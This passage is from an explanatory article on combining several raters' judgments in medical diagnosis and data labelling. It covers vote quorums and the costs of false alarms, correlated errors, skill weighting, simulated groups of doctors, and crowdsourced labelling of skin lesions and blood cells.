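Patients may accept many more false alarms for each case found than the doctor with the 10% threshold does. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals chose between two versions of a bowel cancer scan, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The patients' median works out at about 4,250 and the professionals' at about 1,250. In the fifteen-rater example, the best quorum is two at either group's median. It would find about four more serious cases than a quorum of four but raise some 1,650 more false alarms.

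These were hypothetical choices about one kind of scan, and the figures vary widely between studies. People in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* accepted 205 false positives for each life saved. The paper cites a breast cancer study with a figure of about 48, and another in which 37% of women would accept 10,000. Finding a cancer doesn't always save a life, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the bowel cancer ones. If we still treat each missed case as a death, the quorum in the example is three votes at 205 false positives, four at 48 and two at 10,000.

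A group can sometimes agree on a quorum without agreeing on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suggest working out which thresholds remain best over the whole plausible range of ratios. In this example, a quorum of four is best whether someone thinks a miss is ten or ninety times as bad as a false alarm. But no single quorum is best for both a patient who puts the ratio at 4,000 and a doctor who puts it at nine.

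### When raters miss the same cases

The figures so far assume independent errors, and a low quorum helps much less if raters tend to miss the same cases. Suppose each rater flags 75% of the 25 serious cases that look typical, but only 5% of the 25 atypical ones, which look so harmless that raters flag them no more often than cases that really are harmless. Average sensitivity is still 40%, but a quorum of four now finds 25 serious cases instead of 45, nearly all of them typical. A majority rule also finds about 25, with almost no false alarms, so lowering the quorum to four adds almost nothing. Even a single-vote quorum finds only 38, and it catches the atypical ones only by chance.

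Lowering the quorum helps more when raters can spot some of the atypical cases. If they flag 65% of the typical cases and 15% of the atypical ones, a quorum of four finds 29 cases and a quorum of two finds 42, though the quorum of two still raises the same 1,701 false alarms.

Shared false alarms do as much damage. If one harmless case in ten resembles a serious one and is flagged by 40% of raters, and raters flag only about 1% of the other harmless cases, the overall false positive rate is still 5%. But a quorum of four now raises about 905 false alarms instead of 54, which is more than a single rater raises. A clinic could detect this without biopsies by counting the cases that get four or more votes. There would be about 950 among the 10,000 cases, compared with about 100 if errors were independent.

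Li and Hai measured how much such dependence matters for AI models. They had 28 language models vote on tasks with known answers, such as whether a program was correct, and compared rules for turning the votes into decisions at several cost ratios. Majority voting had a loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost, with errors treated as independent, reduced the loss to 52.5, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.8. Most of the gain came from replacing majority rule with a cost-based threshold, so a quorum calculated as if errors were independent can be a reasonable start. However, nearly half the items in at least two of their four tasks were faulty, and shared errors could do more damage where only one case in two hundred is serious.

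Asking the same model again helped very little, since its repeated answers had a median error correlation of about 1. Taking a majority vote of repeated answers can even reduce accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested a model that graded coding work against rubrics. The model was usually wrong on a fifth of the criteria. On those criteria, a single answer was right 10.5% of the time, and the majority vote of nine answers was never right.

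Even a quorum of one vote misses a case that nobody flags. *JuryProbe* (2026) makes this point about panels of AI models that check facts. If every model accepts the same false claim, a rule that refers disagreements to a stricter check won't refer that claim. Likewise, a hospital that sends only disputed scans to a third reader won't send a scan that the first two readers both wrongly cleared.

### When nobody knows the error rates

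The choice of quorum also depends on estimates of the raters' sensitivity and false positive rate, which may be wrong. If the fifteen raters' sensitivity were 25% instead of 40%, a quorum of four would find 27 serious cases instead of 45. If their false positive rate were 10% instead of 5%, the same quorum would raise about 553 false alarms, ten times as many as planned.

The false positive rate is easier to check than sensitivity. Almost all cases are harmless, so it is close to the share of all votes that are positive, which is easy to count. Measuring sensitivity requires known serious cases, and test results may not carry over to the clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms there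 showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Their false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.

With these rates, a positive reading multiplies the odds of cancer by a little over three in both settings. A negative reading divides the odds by about 6 in the laboratory but by only 2.7 in the clinic. A hospital that set its quorum from the laboratory results would therefore give too much weight to negative readings and require too many votes to raise the alarm.

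Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that a majority vote can amplify this caution. Students who knew that 10% of the blood cells they would see were cancerous missed 51.1% of those cells, and majorities of three, five and seven students missed progressively more. In a second experiment, on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the cells were cancerous and some users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities for habitual over- or underestimation and averaged nine per image. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous, yet a cutoff of 50% would classify them all as healthy. That cutoff missed about 55% of all the cancerous cells. Recalibrating the averages themselves against images with known answers reduced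 the misses to about 9%, with a false positive rate of around 3%. This correction works much like lowering the number of votes needed to raise the alarm, and it requires known cases but not an explanation of why people underestimate.

The quorum can also change raters' error rates. A rater who knows that one vote will send a patient for a biopsy may not report a faint suspicion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, proved that the best quorum is the same whether members vote honestly or strategically, provided they all want the same outcome and each holds only a yes-or-no opinion. The result fails when members can be more or less sure, as doctors usually are.

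### How much a lone alarm is worth

Like a simple majority vote, a quorum ignores differences in skill. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give a version of the log-odds weights for raters with two error rates. For a rater with sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the weight is

log( s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s)) )

and the group flags a case when the weights of those who voted yes reach a threshold set by the prevalence, the costs and everyone's error rates. A lay rater with the rates used above gets a weight of 2.5. A specialist who flags 80% of serious cases and 1% of harmless ones gets 6.0.

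Suppose this specialist and two such lay raters look at a case. The specialist's alarm multiplies the odds that the case is serious by 80. Even if both lay raters disagree, the probability is about 14%, enough for the doctor who orders a biopsy at 10%. If only one lay rater raises the alarm, the probability is 0.5%, the same as before anyone looked. If both lay raters raise it and the specialist doesn't, the probability is 6%, which is too low for this doctor but enough for one who acts at 5%.

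In a larger group, even the specialist's lone alarm looks like weak evidence. If fourteen lay raters all say "harmless", the calculated odds of disease are about 1 to 1,550. That figure is right only if the lay raters could have recognised the disease. If the case is of an atypical kind that they flag no more often than harmless cases, their votes are not evidence, and the probability of disease is 29%, based on the specialist's alarm alone. The group can't tell from the votes which situation it is in, but the specialist may be able to show which by pointing out a feature the others weren't trained to see.

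Someone who cannot tell the two situations apart can still compare how many false alarms would come from acting on lone alarms. Acting on every alarm from the specialist would produce about 100 false alarms in the 10,000 cases and find 40 of the 50 serious cases. Acting on every alarm from any of the fourteen lay raters would produce about 5,100 false alarms.

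## Pooled diagnoses by doctors: groups simulated from past readings

The formulas for pooling don't specify how accurate real doctors are or how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this by simulating groups rather than convening panels. They start from a study in which many doctors judged the same cases alone, draw a few of those doctors at random and treat them as a group. They combine the group's recorded answers for each case using a rule such as majority vote, then compare the result with the known diagnosis. They repeat this with new random groups, often hundreds or thousands of times. Because the readings already exist, researchers can try many group sizes and rules on the same cases with almost no extra work.

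Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin has led much of this work. innovations-report's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* describes his team's 2015 study, which used 16,029 online readings of skin lesions by 122 medical professionals. In one of the study's two collections, 40 experienced dermatologists each judged 108 lesions, all with a biopsy result. Working alone, they had a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 17%, compared with 91% and 14% for groups of three.

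If the dermatologists' errors had been independent, a two-out-of-three vote would have reached a sensitivity of 92% and a false positive rate of about 8%. The simulated groups therefore achieved most of the possible gain in sensitivity but only about a third of the possible reduction in false alarms. Dermatologists apparently tend to misjudge the same harmless lesions, so a second or third dermatologist often repeats the mistake. If the same rates held for 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, a group of three would find about 55 cancers and raise 132 false alarms, compared with 50 cancers and 160 false alarms for a single dermatologist.

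These figures compare a group with the average doctor, which is a low standard for a hospital that knows who its best reader is. Early reports made the stronger claim that groups could beat their best member. According to innovations-report, three opinions were enough to do this when judging skin lesions. IGB, the German freshwater research institute where some of the team worked on animal groups, cited the mammography study by Wolf and colleagues and announced that five readings outperformed the best radiologist in the group.

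### When the group beats its best doctor

In 2016 Kurvers and colleagues tested when this stronger claim is true. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* summarises the study, which used more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors from earlier research on breast and skin cancer. The team compared the best doctor in each simulated group with majority vote and with a rule that adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The confidence rule also works for a group of two, where a vote cannot settle a disagreement.

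Under both rules, the group beat its best member only when the members were about equally accurate; otherwise, the best doctor did better alone. This held for different group sizes and whether the best doctor was strong or weak. The arithmetic for three raters of unequal skill predicts the same pattern.

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) describes the two sets of readings in more detail. The breast readings came from 101 American radiologists, out of 409 the original researchers had invited. They read 155 screening mammograms on computers at home or at work and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. Of the women, 27 received a cancer diagnosis within a year, and the other 128 remained free of cancer for two years. The skin readings came from the 40 dermatologists mentioned above, and 27 of the 108 lesions they assessed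 were melanomas.

A replication on a different kind of image gives the clearest account of how to measure similarity. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, used images of the lower spine. Five chiropractors, three chiropractic radiologists and five medical radiologists had each judged 300 X-rays, of which 50 showed a serious problem such as a tumour, an infection or a fracture. The team scored each rater with Youden's index:

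J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a rater who guesses scores 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. The measure of similarity is the average difference in J between pairs of group members. If three raters score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average is 0.2.

A clinic can rely on its best rater only if it knows who that is. The team therefore formed every possible group of three raters and used 70% of the images to identify each group's best member and measure how similar the three were in skill. It then compared the majority's answers with the best member's on the remaining 30%, and repeated this with 500 random splits of the images. Again, the majority beat the best member only when the three had similar skills.

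The majority did better on J than the average member in all 250 groups drawn at each size from three to nine. The largest improvement came from going from one rater to three. Specificity improved reliably in groups of three and five, but sensitivity did so only in groups of seven and nine. A clinic that added two readers to miss fewer tumours might mostly get fewer false alarms, unless it also lowered the number of votes needed to flag an image.

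The study also included magnetic resonance (MR) images of the spine. Two experienced radiologists set the reference standard for these images, and a third settled disagreements. All 24 possible groups of three raters did better than their average member. However, this result compares the raters' votes with the experts' votes, so if both had learned the same wrong reading, a majority that repeated it would be scored as correct. Such shared mistakes are possible even though the experts disagreed on only six images. The X-rays had a firmer standard, based on clinical findings and, where available, laboratory results and further scans.

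These groups included chiropractors and radiologists, so members of different professions can satisfy the similarity condition, which depends on how accurate each member is at the task. HCPLive (2026) reports on a study of skin lesions in which doctors with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time and those with less than three years in dermatology 68.2%. For a question with two possible answers and independent errors, a vote between one doctor at 74.2% and two at 68.2% would be right 78.7% of the time, so an average gap of six points is small enough for pooling to help. Individual doctors can differ by much more than these averages do, though, so pooling may not help a particular group of three.

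### Finding good raters without known answers

To form groups of similar and high skill, one needs to know how accurate each rater is, and often nobody has recorded the right answers. In their 2019 paper, Kurvers and colleagues propose to choose the raters who agree most often with the others. A rater with accuracy p and a colleague with accuracy q, whose errors are independent, will give the same yes-or-no answer in this share of cases:

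agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

More accurate raters agree with a colleague more often, as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with them in 74% of cases, and a rater who is right 70% of the time agrees in 62%. If the colleague is right 40% of the time, the order reverses, and the better rater agrees in 42% of cases while the worse one agrees in 46%. Averaging over many colleagues reduces the risk of comparing raters against a single bad one, but it doesn't help if most of the colleagues are usually wrong.

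Raters' agreement with others had a rank correlation with their balanced accuracy of 0.83 in the skin readings and 0.56 in the breast readings. Good raters resembled one another more than poor raters did. When the team chose raters by their agreement on some cases and tested them on others, 20 to 30 cases were enough to pick out people who did well. Groups of three whose members often agreed also reached better majority decisions, mainly because their members were more accurate. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theoretical case for including people who make different mistakes.

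Agreement failed to identify the right people on cases where most raters were wrong. It can identify dermatologists who are good at diagnosing ordinary lesions, but not the one who recognises a deceptive melanoma that the others miss. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness when most raters make the same error.

The method could also be biased toward raters who seldom flag anything, especially when a disease is rare. The formula gives each rater a single accuracy, and Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would separate sensitivity from specificity. The average radiologist in the breast readings had a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 34%. If errors were independent, two such radiologists would agree on about 57% of the 155 mammograms, while someone who called every mammogram healthy would agree with a typical radiologist on 59%. If only 6% of cases were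 cancers, the figures would be 56% and 63%. Real radiologists agree more than this because they react to the same features, and the method did work on these readings, though less well than on the skin lesions. But a developer who used it to choose people to label images of a rare disease would need to check for this bias.

For rating chatbot answers, the method suits questions of fact, such as the correct dose of a drug. On questions of preference, it would exclude people with unusual needs. Dawid and Skene's method would similarly reduce their influence.

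### Evening out differences in readiness to call cancer

Two doctors can be equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue and still require different amounts of evidence before they say "cancer". In a standard statistical model of such judgments, one radiologist might flag 89% of cancers and 40% of healthy cases, while an equally skilled but more cautious colleague flags 60% and 11%. A woman's chance of being recalled then depends partly on which radiologist reads her mammogram.

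Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, measured how much pooling reduces the luck of which doctors read a case. They repeatedly drew two radiologists from the breast readings and compared their sensitivities, which differed by 13 percentage points on average. When they compared two groups of five that decided by majority, the average difference was 6 points. The figures for dermatologists were the same. Groups also differed less than individuals in specificity and in how readily they diagnosed cancer.

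For 71 of the 155 mammograms, two randomly chosen radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing. Pooling also reduced the number of these cases. This could make screening fairer, since women with similar mammograms would more often get the same decision.

But agreement between groups doesn't mean they are right. Suppose each doctor recognises a deceptive kind of tumour only 25% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two doctors disagree on 37.5% of these tumours and two groups of five on only about 19%, because each group misses 90% of them. Kurvers and colleagues note that where a majority is likely to be wrong, less variation means fewer correct decisions and perhaps more misplaced trust.

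Majority voting also does not correct a bias that most doctors share. In these readings, pooling brought the groups' thresholds closer together, but the average threshold stayed the same or moved only slightly. If radiologists on the whole recall too few women, a group of five will do the same more consistently, and the remedy is to change the quorum.

### Diagnoses with thousands of possible answers

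Most patients' problems have more than two possible diagnoses. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied general diagnosis using 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students write up patients and diagnose one another's cases. Each of the 2,069 participants gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For each case, the team drew ten lists, used one as the individual's answer and formed groups of two to nine from the rest.

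The team combined the lists with the points rule described earlier for dermatologists' lists, which gives one point for a first place and less for lower ones. An answer counted as correct if the case author's diagnosis was among the top three, for individuals and groups alike. Accuracy rose from 62.5% for individuals to about 75% for groups of two and 85.6% for groups of nine. Training made less difference than group size:

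| Who gave the answer | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| One medical student | 55.8% |
| One fully qualified (attending) physician | 63.9% |
| One resident or fellow (a doctor still in training) | 65.5% |
| Nine people, none of them attending physicians | 82.1% |
| Nine people, any level | 85.6% |
| Nine people, none of them students | 86.2% |

In the study's best-known result, 54 specialists were right 66.3% of the time on 166 cases from their own field, such as heart cases for cardiologists. Groups of non-specialists, meaning people whose specialty didn't match the case, were right on 77.7% of these cases with two members and 85.5% with nine. The groups consisted of doctors and medical students, so the result isn't evidence about lay people.

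The specialists also had little advantage individually. Individuals from other fields were right on 63.9% of the same cases, only 2.4 percentage points lower, and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Teaching cases may favour generalists, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. So the result fits the similarity condition, because the groups combined people who were nearly as good as the specialist at this task. It doesn't mean that nine general physicians would beat a cardiologist at reading a difficult heart scan. The study also didn't test whether several cardiologists would do better than a mixed group of the same size.

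More than a third of the participants solved only one case in the sample, far too few to measure their skill. The study can therefore show that groups beat the average doctor and the average specialist, but not that they beat their own best member.

Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, found a flaw in how Barnett and colleagues had counted votes. A physician had compared the answers with the correct diagnosis by hand and merged different names for it, but nobody had merged different names for wrong diagnoses. Suppose two doctors put pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) first, while three put a heart attack first under three different names. If the clot is correct, the heart attack's names stay separate, so the clot wins with two points against one for each name. If those names were merged, the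 heart attack would win with three. The method also couldn't work in a clinic, where nobody yet knows which diagnosis is correct.

Kurvers and colleagues replaced the physician with software that matches each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a large dictionary of medical terms that lists synonyms. The software matches "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" to the same entry, but "sleep apnea" to a different one. They kept the 1,333 cases whose correct diagnosis had an exact match and discarded participants' answers that had none. The correct diagnosis was in the top three for 46% of individuals and 76% of groups of ten. Groups also did better than individuals across medical specialties and levels of training.

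Individuals score lower here than in Barnett and colleagues' study, probably because the software gives no credit to a doctor who has the right idea but words it unusually. This could also inflate the benefit of pooling, since among ten people someone is likely to use a term the software recognises. Part of the rise from 46% to 76% may therefore come from better wording rather than better diagnosis. Still, the gain remained after a correction that removed an unfair advantage for the right answer, so the earlier result can't have been just an artefact of hand matching.

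Both studies counted a group as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in its list of three, which matters when raters disagree about a dangerous disease. With one answer instead of three, Barnett and colleagues' groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time, a drop of 15 points. Under the same points rule, the dermatologists who split between hemangioma and melanoma in the opening example would have put hemangioma first and melanoma second. A doctor who saw the list could then order a biopsy, but if a developer kept only the first answer as a training label, the label would omit melanoma.

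### Going by confidence or seniority

A group that can't measure its members' skill could instead trust its most confident or most senior member. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) tested pooling on 285 medical students who diagnosed simulated emergency patients. Choosing the most confident member's answer worked best in groups of up to four, but the most common answer did better in larger groups. Pooling five students' answers raised accuracy by 22 percentage points.

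Confidence was less useful to family doctors. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups from two earlier experiments in Britain. In one, 260 general practitioners worked through nine written cases online and had to ask for the information they wanted. In the other, 30 practitioners talked to actors who played patients in a mock consulting room. In both experiments, the group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average doctor's. More confident doctors were somewhat more accurate on the written cases, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy with the actors, and following the most confident doctor didn't help.

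Following the doctor with the most years in general practice made the groups less accurate. Years in practice are evidently not the same as skill at the task, though the more experienced doctors did better in the skin-lesion study that HCPLive reports. A developer who gives senior clinicians' ratings more weight should check that those clinicians are more accurate on the kind of answer being rated.

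Confidence may matter more when most raters miss the crucial sign. Juni, a researcher quoted by UC Santa Barbara, pointed out that a majority vote fails if only a few observers happen to look at the target, but averaging everyone's confidence could work if those few are very sure of what they saw. The practitioners' results with the actors are a reason for caution, since a doctor can also be very sure of a mistake.

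### What simulated groups leave out

Several of these papers reuse the same data, so their findings are not fully independent. The 2016, 2019 and 2021 studies by Kurvers and colleagues all draw on the same radiologists' and dermatologists' readings, and Wolf and colleagues used the same radiologists' readings too. If these mammograms were unusually well suited to pooling, all these papers would share the bias. The two studies of general diagnosis also use data from the same platform and period. The spine images and the general practitioners' cases are separate evidence, but both sets are small.

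Real colleagues also talk to each other. Hautz (2020) discusses an experiment in which medical students working alone diagnosed 50% of simulated patients correctly and pairs working together 67.8%. Artificial pairs built from the students who had worked alone got only 56.7% right, which wasn't clearly better than one student. Further simulations suggested that outperforming a real pair would take three independent students, with the most confident one deciding. A simulation can therefore underestimate what a team would achieve, and it can't show whether a senior doctor would talk the others out of a correct diagnosis. These limits matter less for labelling data, where raters usually work alone and a fixed rule combines their answers.

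The test cases also differed from ordinary work. Cancer was present in 17% of the mammograms and melanoma in 25% of the skin lesions, whereas 6% of urgent referrals in England have any skin cancer. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, so a majority vote that works on a test set may miss too many in a clinic. The skin collection's creators chose lesions with good photographs, and the Human Diagnosis Project removes or revises cases that users find unclear. Pooling probably helps less with the blurrier pictures that patients or busy staff take.

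Estimates of each doctor's skill are based on few diseased cases. With 27 cancers, one more miss lowers a radiologist's sensitivity by almost four points. If two radiologists each find 76% of cancers in the long run and their misses are independent, their scores on such a test would differ by about nine points on average by chance alone. The measured difference between radiologists was 13 points, so a good part of it may be chance, though less if some cancers are easy for everyone. A hospital that used a test of this size to decide which readers were similar enough in skill to pool could easily leave out one who was as good as the rest.

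Only the general practitioners' experiment with actors resembled seeing patients, and it had just twelve scripted cases. In a real consultation, doctors also decide what to ask and which tests to order. Several doctors who each see the patient may uncover different facts, which could make their errors less alike than if they had all read the same page. But they may all skip the same test, and then their agreement adds little. Even with written cases, Blanchard and colleagues found that pooling didn't improve accuracy for every patient. They had expected it to work where the most common diagnosis was right and the doctors who erred made different mistakes. A doctor facing a new patient doesn't know whether either condition holds.

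## Experiments with non-expert crowds

An AI model may need thousands of labelled images, and doctors' time is scarce and expensive. Companies and universities have therefore tried using more raters with less training. Many of the experiments ran on DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* (Winn, 2023) traces the app to Erik Duhaime's doctoral research. He found that medical students as a group could classify skin lesions more accurately than dermatologists, provided that he kept testing each student on cases with known answers. Duhaime later co-founded Centaur Labs, which runs the app. According to Winn, about half the users are medical students, and Duhaime calls such raters "semiexperts".

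### Seven kinds of skin lesion

In an experiment published in 2023, Duhaime's team asked app users to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven types: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous growth called actinic keratosis, ordinary moles and three other harmless kinds. Of the 315 participants, 56.5% were medical students and 8.8% were preparing for medical school. About a tenth were doctors or nurse practitioners, and another tenth had no medical experience. Almost two-thirds had no dermatology experience.

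Users had 20 seconds for each image. Three-quarters of the images were training images, and the app revealed the right answer after each one. The rest came from a set of 1,511 test images, for which users got no feedback. Users couldn't tell which kind of image they were looking at until they had answered. Each day the ten users who did best on the training images shared $125, as long as they had made at least 100 decisions. After two weeks the team had 35,703 votes on the test images, or about 24 per image. The simplest way to combine them is a plurality vote, in which the answer with the most votes wins.

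| How the label is chosen | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Plurality of eight votes | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Plurality of all votes | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| All votes, weighted by each voter's pattern of errors | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Only the voter who did best in training | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Everything called a mole | 60.1% | 14.3% |

In an earlier online contest with the same test images, dermatologists were right 74.7% of the time. Combining eight votes from the app matched that accuracy, and combining all the votes exceeded it. Going from eight votes to about 24 raised accuracy by only three percentage points, perhaps because some photographs don't contain enough information for a definite diagnosis.

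The average user was much less accurate than the average vote, because the more accurate users labelled far more images. Users got 42.7% of the test images right on average. Sixty people, who had practised on hundreds or thousands of images, supplied 77% of all the answers. It isn't clear whether practice made them good or whether people who were good at the task kept playing.

Labels from the app are cheap. The prizes totaled $1,750, or about five cents per vote on a test image, including the cost of the training images. Eight votes cost about 39 cents.

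### Weighting the votes and choosing the voters

The training images gave the researchers a measure of each user's skill, so they could apply the log-odds weights described earlier. With seven possible answers, the formula for a rater with accuracy a becomes:

weight = log(6a/(1 − a))

Someone who guesses at random, and so is right one time in seven, gets a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, an average user who is right 43% of the time gets a weight of about 1.5, and someone who is right 80% of the time gets 3.2. Two average users who agree therefore can't quite outvote the 80% user, but three can.

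These weights raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.6%, or about 21 more correctly labeled images out of 1,511. Weighting each vote directly by the user's accuracy worked equally well, and the two methods chose different labels for only 0.5% of the images. A more elaborate version accounted for each user's typical mistakes, such as calling too many moles melanoma. It reached 79.0%, but it changed the labels on about 90 images for a net gain of only about 12 correct ones. Two sets of labels can evidently be almost equally accurate and still contain different errors, which a model trained on them might learn.

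Discarding weaker voters also helped a little. A plurality vote among the seven best voters on each image was right 80.3% of the time. Combining the four best voters' answers using each voter's pattern of errors reached 80.5%, the highest accuracy of any combination that ignored how common each type was. That figure is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many combinations tried on the same test images.

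Complicated weights also need a lot of data. With only one to five training answers per person, weighting by accuracy did worse than weighting everyone equally, and it needed about 20 answers per person to catch up. The version based on individual errors needed more than 500. A hospital that asks each doctor to label a few dozen images could at most use the simple weights.

### The best rater and the rare lesions

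The crowd outperformed its best single voter in balanced accuracy but not in overall accuracy. Taking only the answer of whichever voter on each image had done best in training was right 78.0% of the time, almost the same as counting everybody's vote, but its balanced accuracy was 69.0% against the crowd's 78.2%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the sensitivities for seven types, so each type counts equally however few images it has. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the loss must have fallen mainly on types with few images. Using the eleven best voters instead of one raised balanced accuracy to 79.6%.

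Some of the rare types were harmless, so this gap doesn't measure missed cancers. A better measure is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant or precancerous lesion gets a higher score for malignancy than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The best voter alone reached 78%, and the thirteen best voters together reached 94%. Part of the difference arises because a single vote doesn't show how sure the voter was. With thirteen votes, a developer can treat three votes for cancer as a warning even if "mole" wins, and can raise or lower that threshold depending on how harmful a missed cancer would be.

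Adding the frequency of each lesion type to the calculation raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy, because it tipped close votes towards common types such as moles and made rare types harder to detect. A developer has to decide which measure matters before choosing a rule.

### "Non-experts" who are doctors

Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, ran a similar contest in Vienna with the same seven types of lesion. They counted as experts only people with more than ten years' experience of dermatoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying lens) and called everyone else "nonexperts". But 44% of those who registered were board-certified dermatologists, and another 26% were training to be. The analysis covered the 37 experts and 1,208 nonexperts who completed enough images, so the nonexperts presumably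 included hundreds of dermatologists.

Single nonexperts chose the right type of lesion 58.6% of the time, single experts 68.4%, and simulated groups of eight nonexperts 68.5%. Rinner and colleagues drew each group's votes at random with replacement, so the same person's answer could count more than once. For an image with only eight ratings, a group would contain about five different people on average, and eight different people might have done a little better.

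The match with the experts looks weaker when the question is whether a lesion is malignant:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One nonexpert | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Eight nonexperts | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 74.0% | 85.8% |

At these rates, eight nonexperts reviewing 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers would find about two more cancers than one expert and raise about 54 more false alarms.

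Rinner and colleagues also used speed as a sign of confidence. Nonexperts were right more often when they answered faster than their own average. Much of this must be because easy images get quick answers, but even on the same images, quick answers were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than nonexperts' answers in general. An app could record speed without asking raters anything extra.

A medical degree may matter less than recent practice. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 DiagnosUs users decide whether lesions were melanomas or moles. Medical students did best. The 54 doctors, only one of them a dermatologist, did no better than people without medical experience. Wolfe suggests that the students had learned about skin lesions recently, while the doctors might not have looked at any for years. The students may also have tried harder.

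### People with no medical training

A study of blood cells gives better evidence about lay people. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues recruited 400 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers looked at 64 labelled pictures, practised on 24 more with feedback, and then estimated the probability that each of 120 white blood cells was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. Three pathologists had agreed on the answer for every image, so the set excluded cells that experts dispute.

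Individually, the workers were right 65.3% of the time. They were also overconfident: when they put the chance of a blast near zero, 28% of the cells were blasts. To correct this, Epping and colleagues used 20 images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, for each worker, and replaced each stated probability p with an adjusted probability q:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α log(p/(1 − p)) + β

An α between 0 and 1 pulls an overconfident worker's answers towards the middle. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, for example, 80% becomes 67%. The other number, β, corrects a habit of giving answers that are too high or too low.

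The adjustment hardly changed the accuracy of individual workers, but it made the group more accurate because overconfident people had less influence on the average. With nine judgments per image, the group's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. With all the judgments, about 74 per image, it rose from 81.6% to 85.1%. The whole group then found 94.5% of blasts, up from 80.1%, but correctly classified 76.3% of other cells, down from 83.0%. Six images with known answers per worker were enough to get most of the benefit.

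Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition models on the crowd's labels and tested them on other images. With five unadjusted judgments per image, 73.5% of the labels were correct, and the models were 81.1% accurate. Adjusting the judgments raised these figures to 77.9% and 84.9%. A model can be more accurate than its labels because careless mistakes follow no pattern that it could learn. However, if most workers mistook one kind of healthy cell for a blast, the model could learn that mistake.

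Lay crowds have had mixed results on other tasks. A review, *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research*, describes volunteers who were about as accurate as pathologists at identifying cancer cells in breast tumour samples from 6,378 patients. In another experiment, a crowd couldn't outperform professionals at finding cancer in 569 breast biopsy images, but the professionals worked faster and more reliably when crowd workers had annotated the images first. Practice alone may not turn lay people into good raters. In *Factors related to the performance of laypersons diagnosing pigmented skin cancer*, people improved only slightly as they judged more lesions and showed signs of fatigue after about 50.

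### Labelling what an image shows

A crowd can also label visible features, such as dots or blood vessels in a skin lesion, and leave the diagnosis to someone else. Developers could use such labels to build a model that shows which features led to its answer. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) first asked 20 experts to mark 31 features in 248 images. The experts agreed so poorly on most features that the team merged them into nine groups and then dropped three.

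DiagnosUs users and a panel of dermatologists then labelled the remaining six. Of the 190 users who gave their occupation, 38% were medical students and 12% were doctors, including two dermatologists. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of raters as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the median agreement between individual users and the dermatologists' majority answer.

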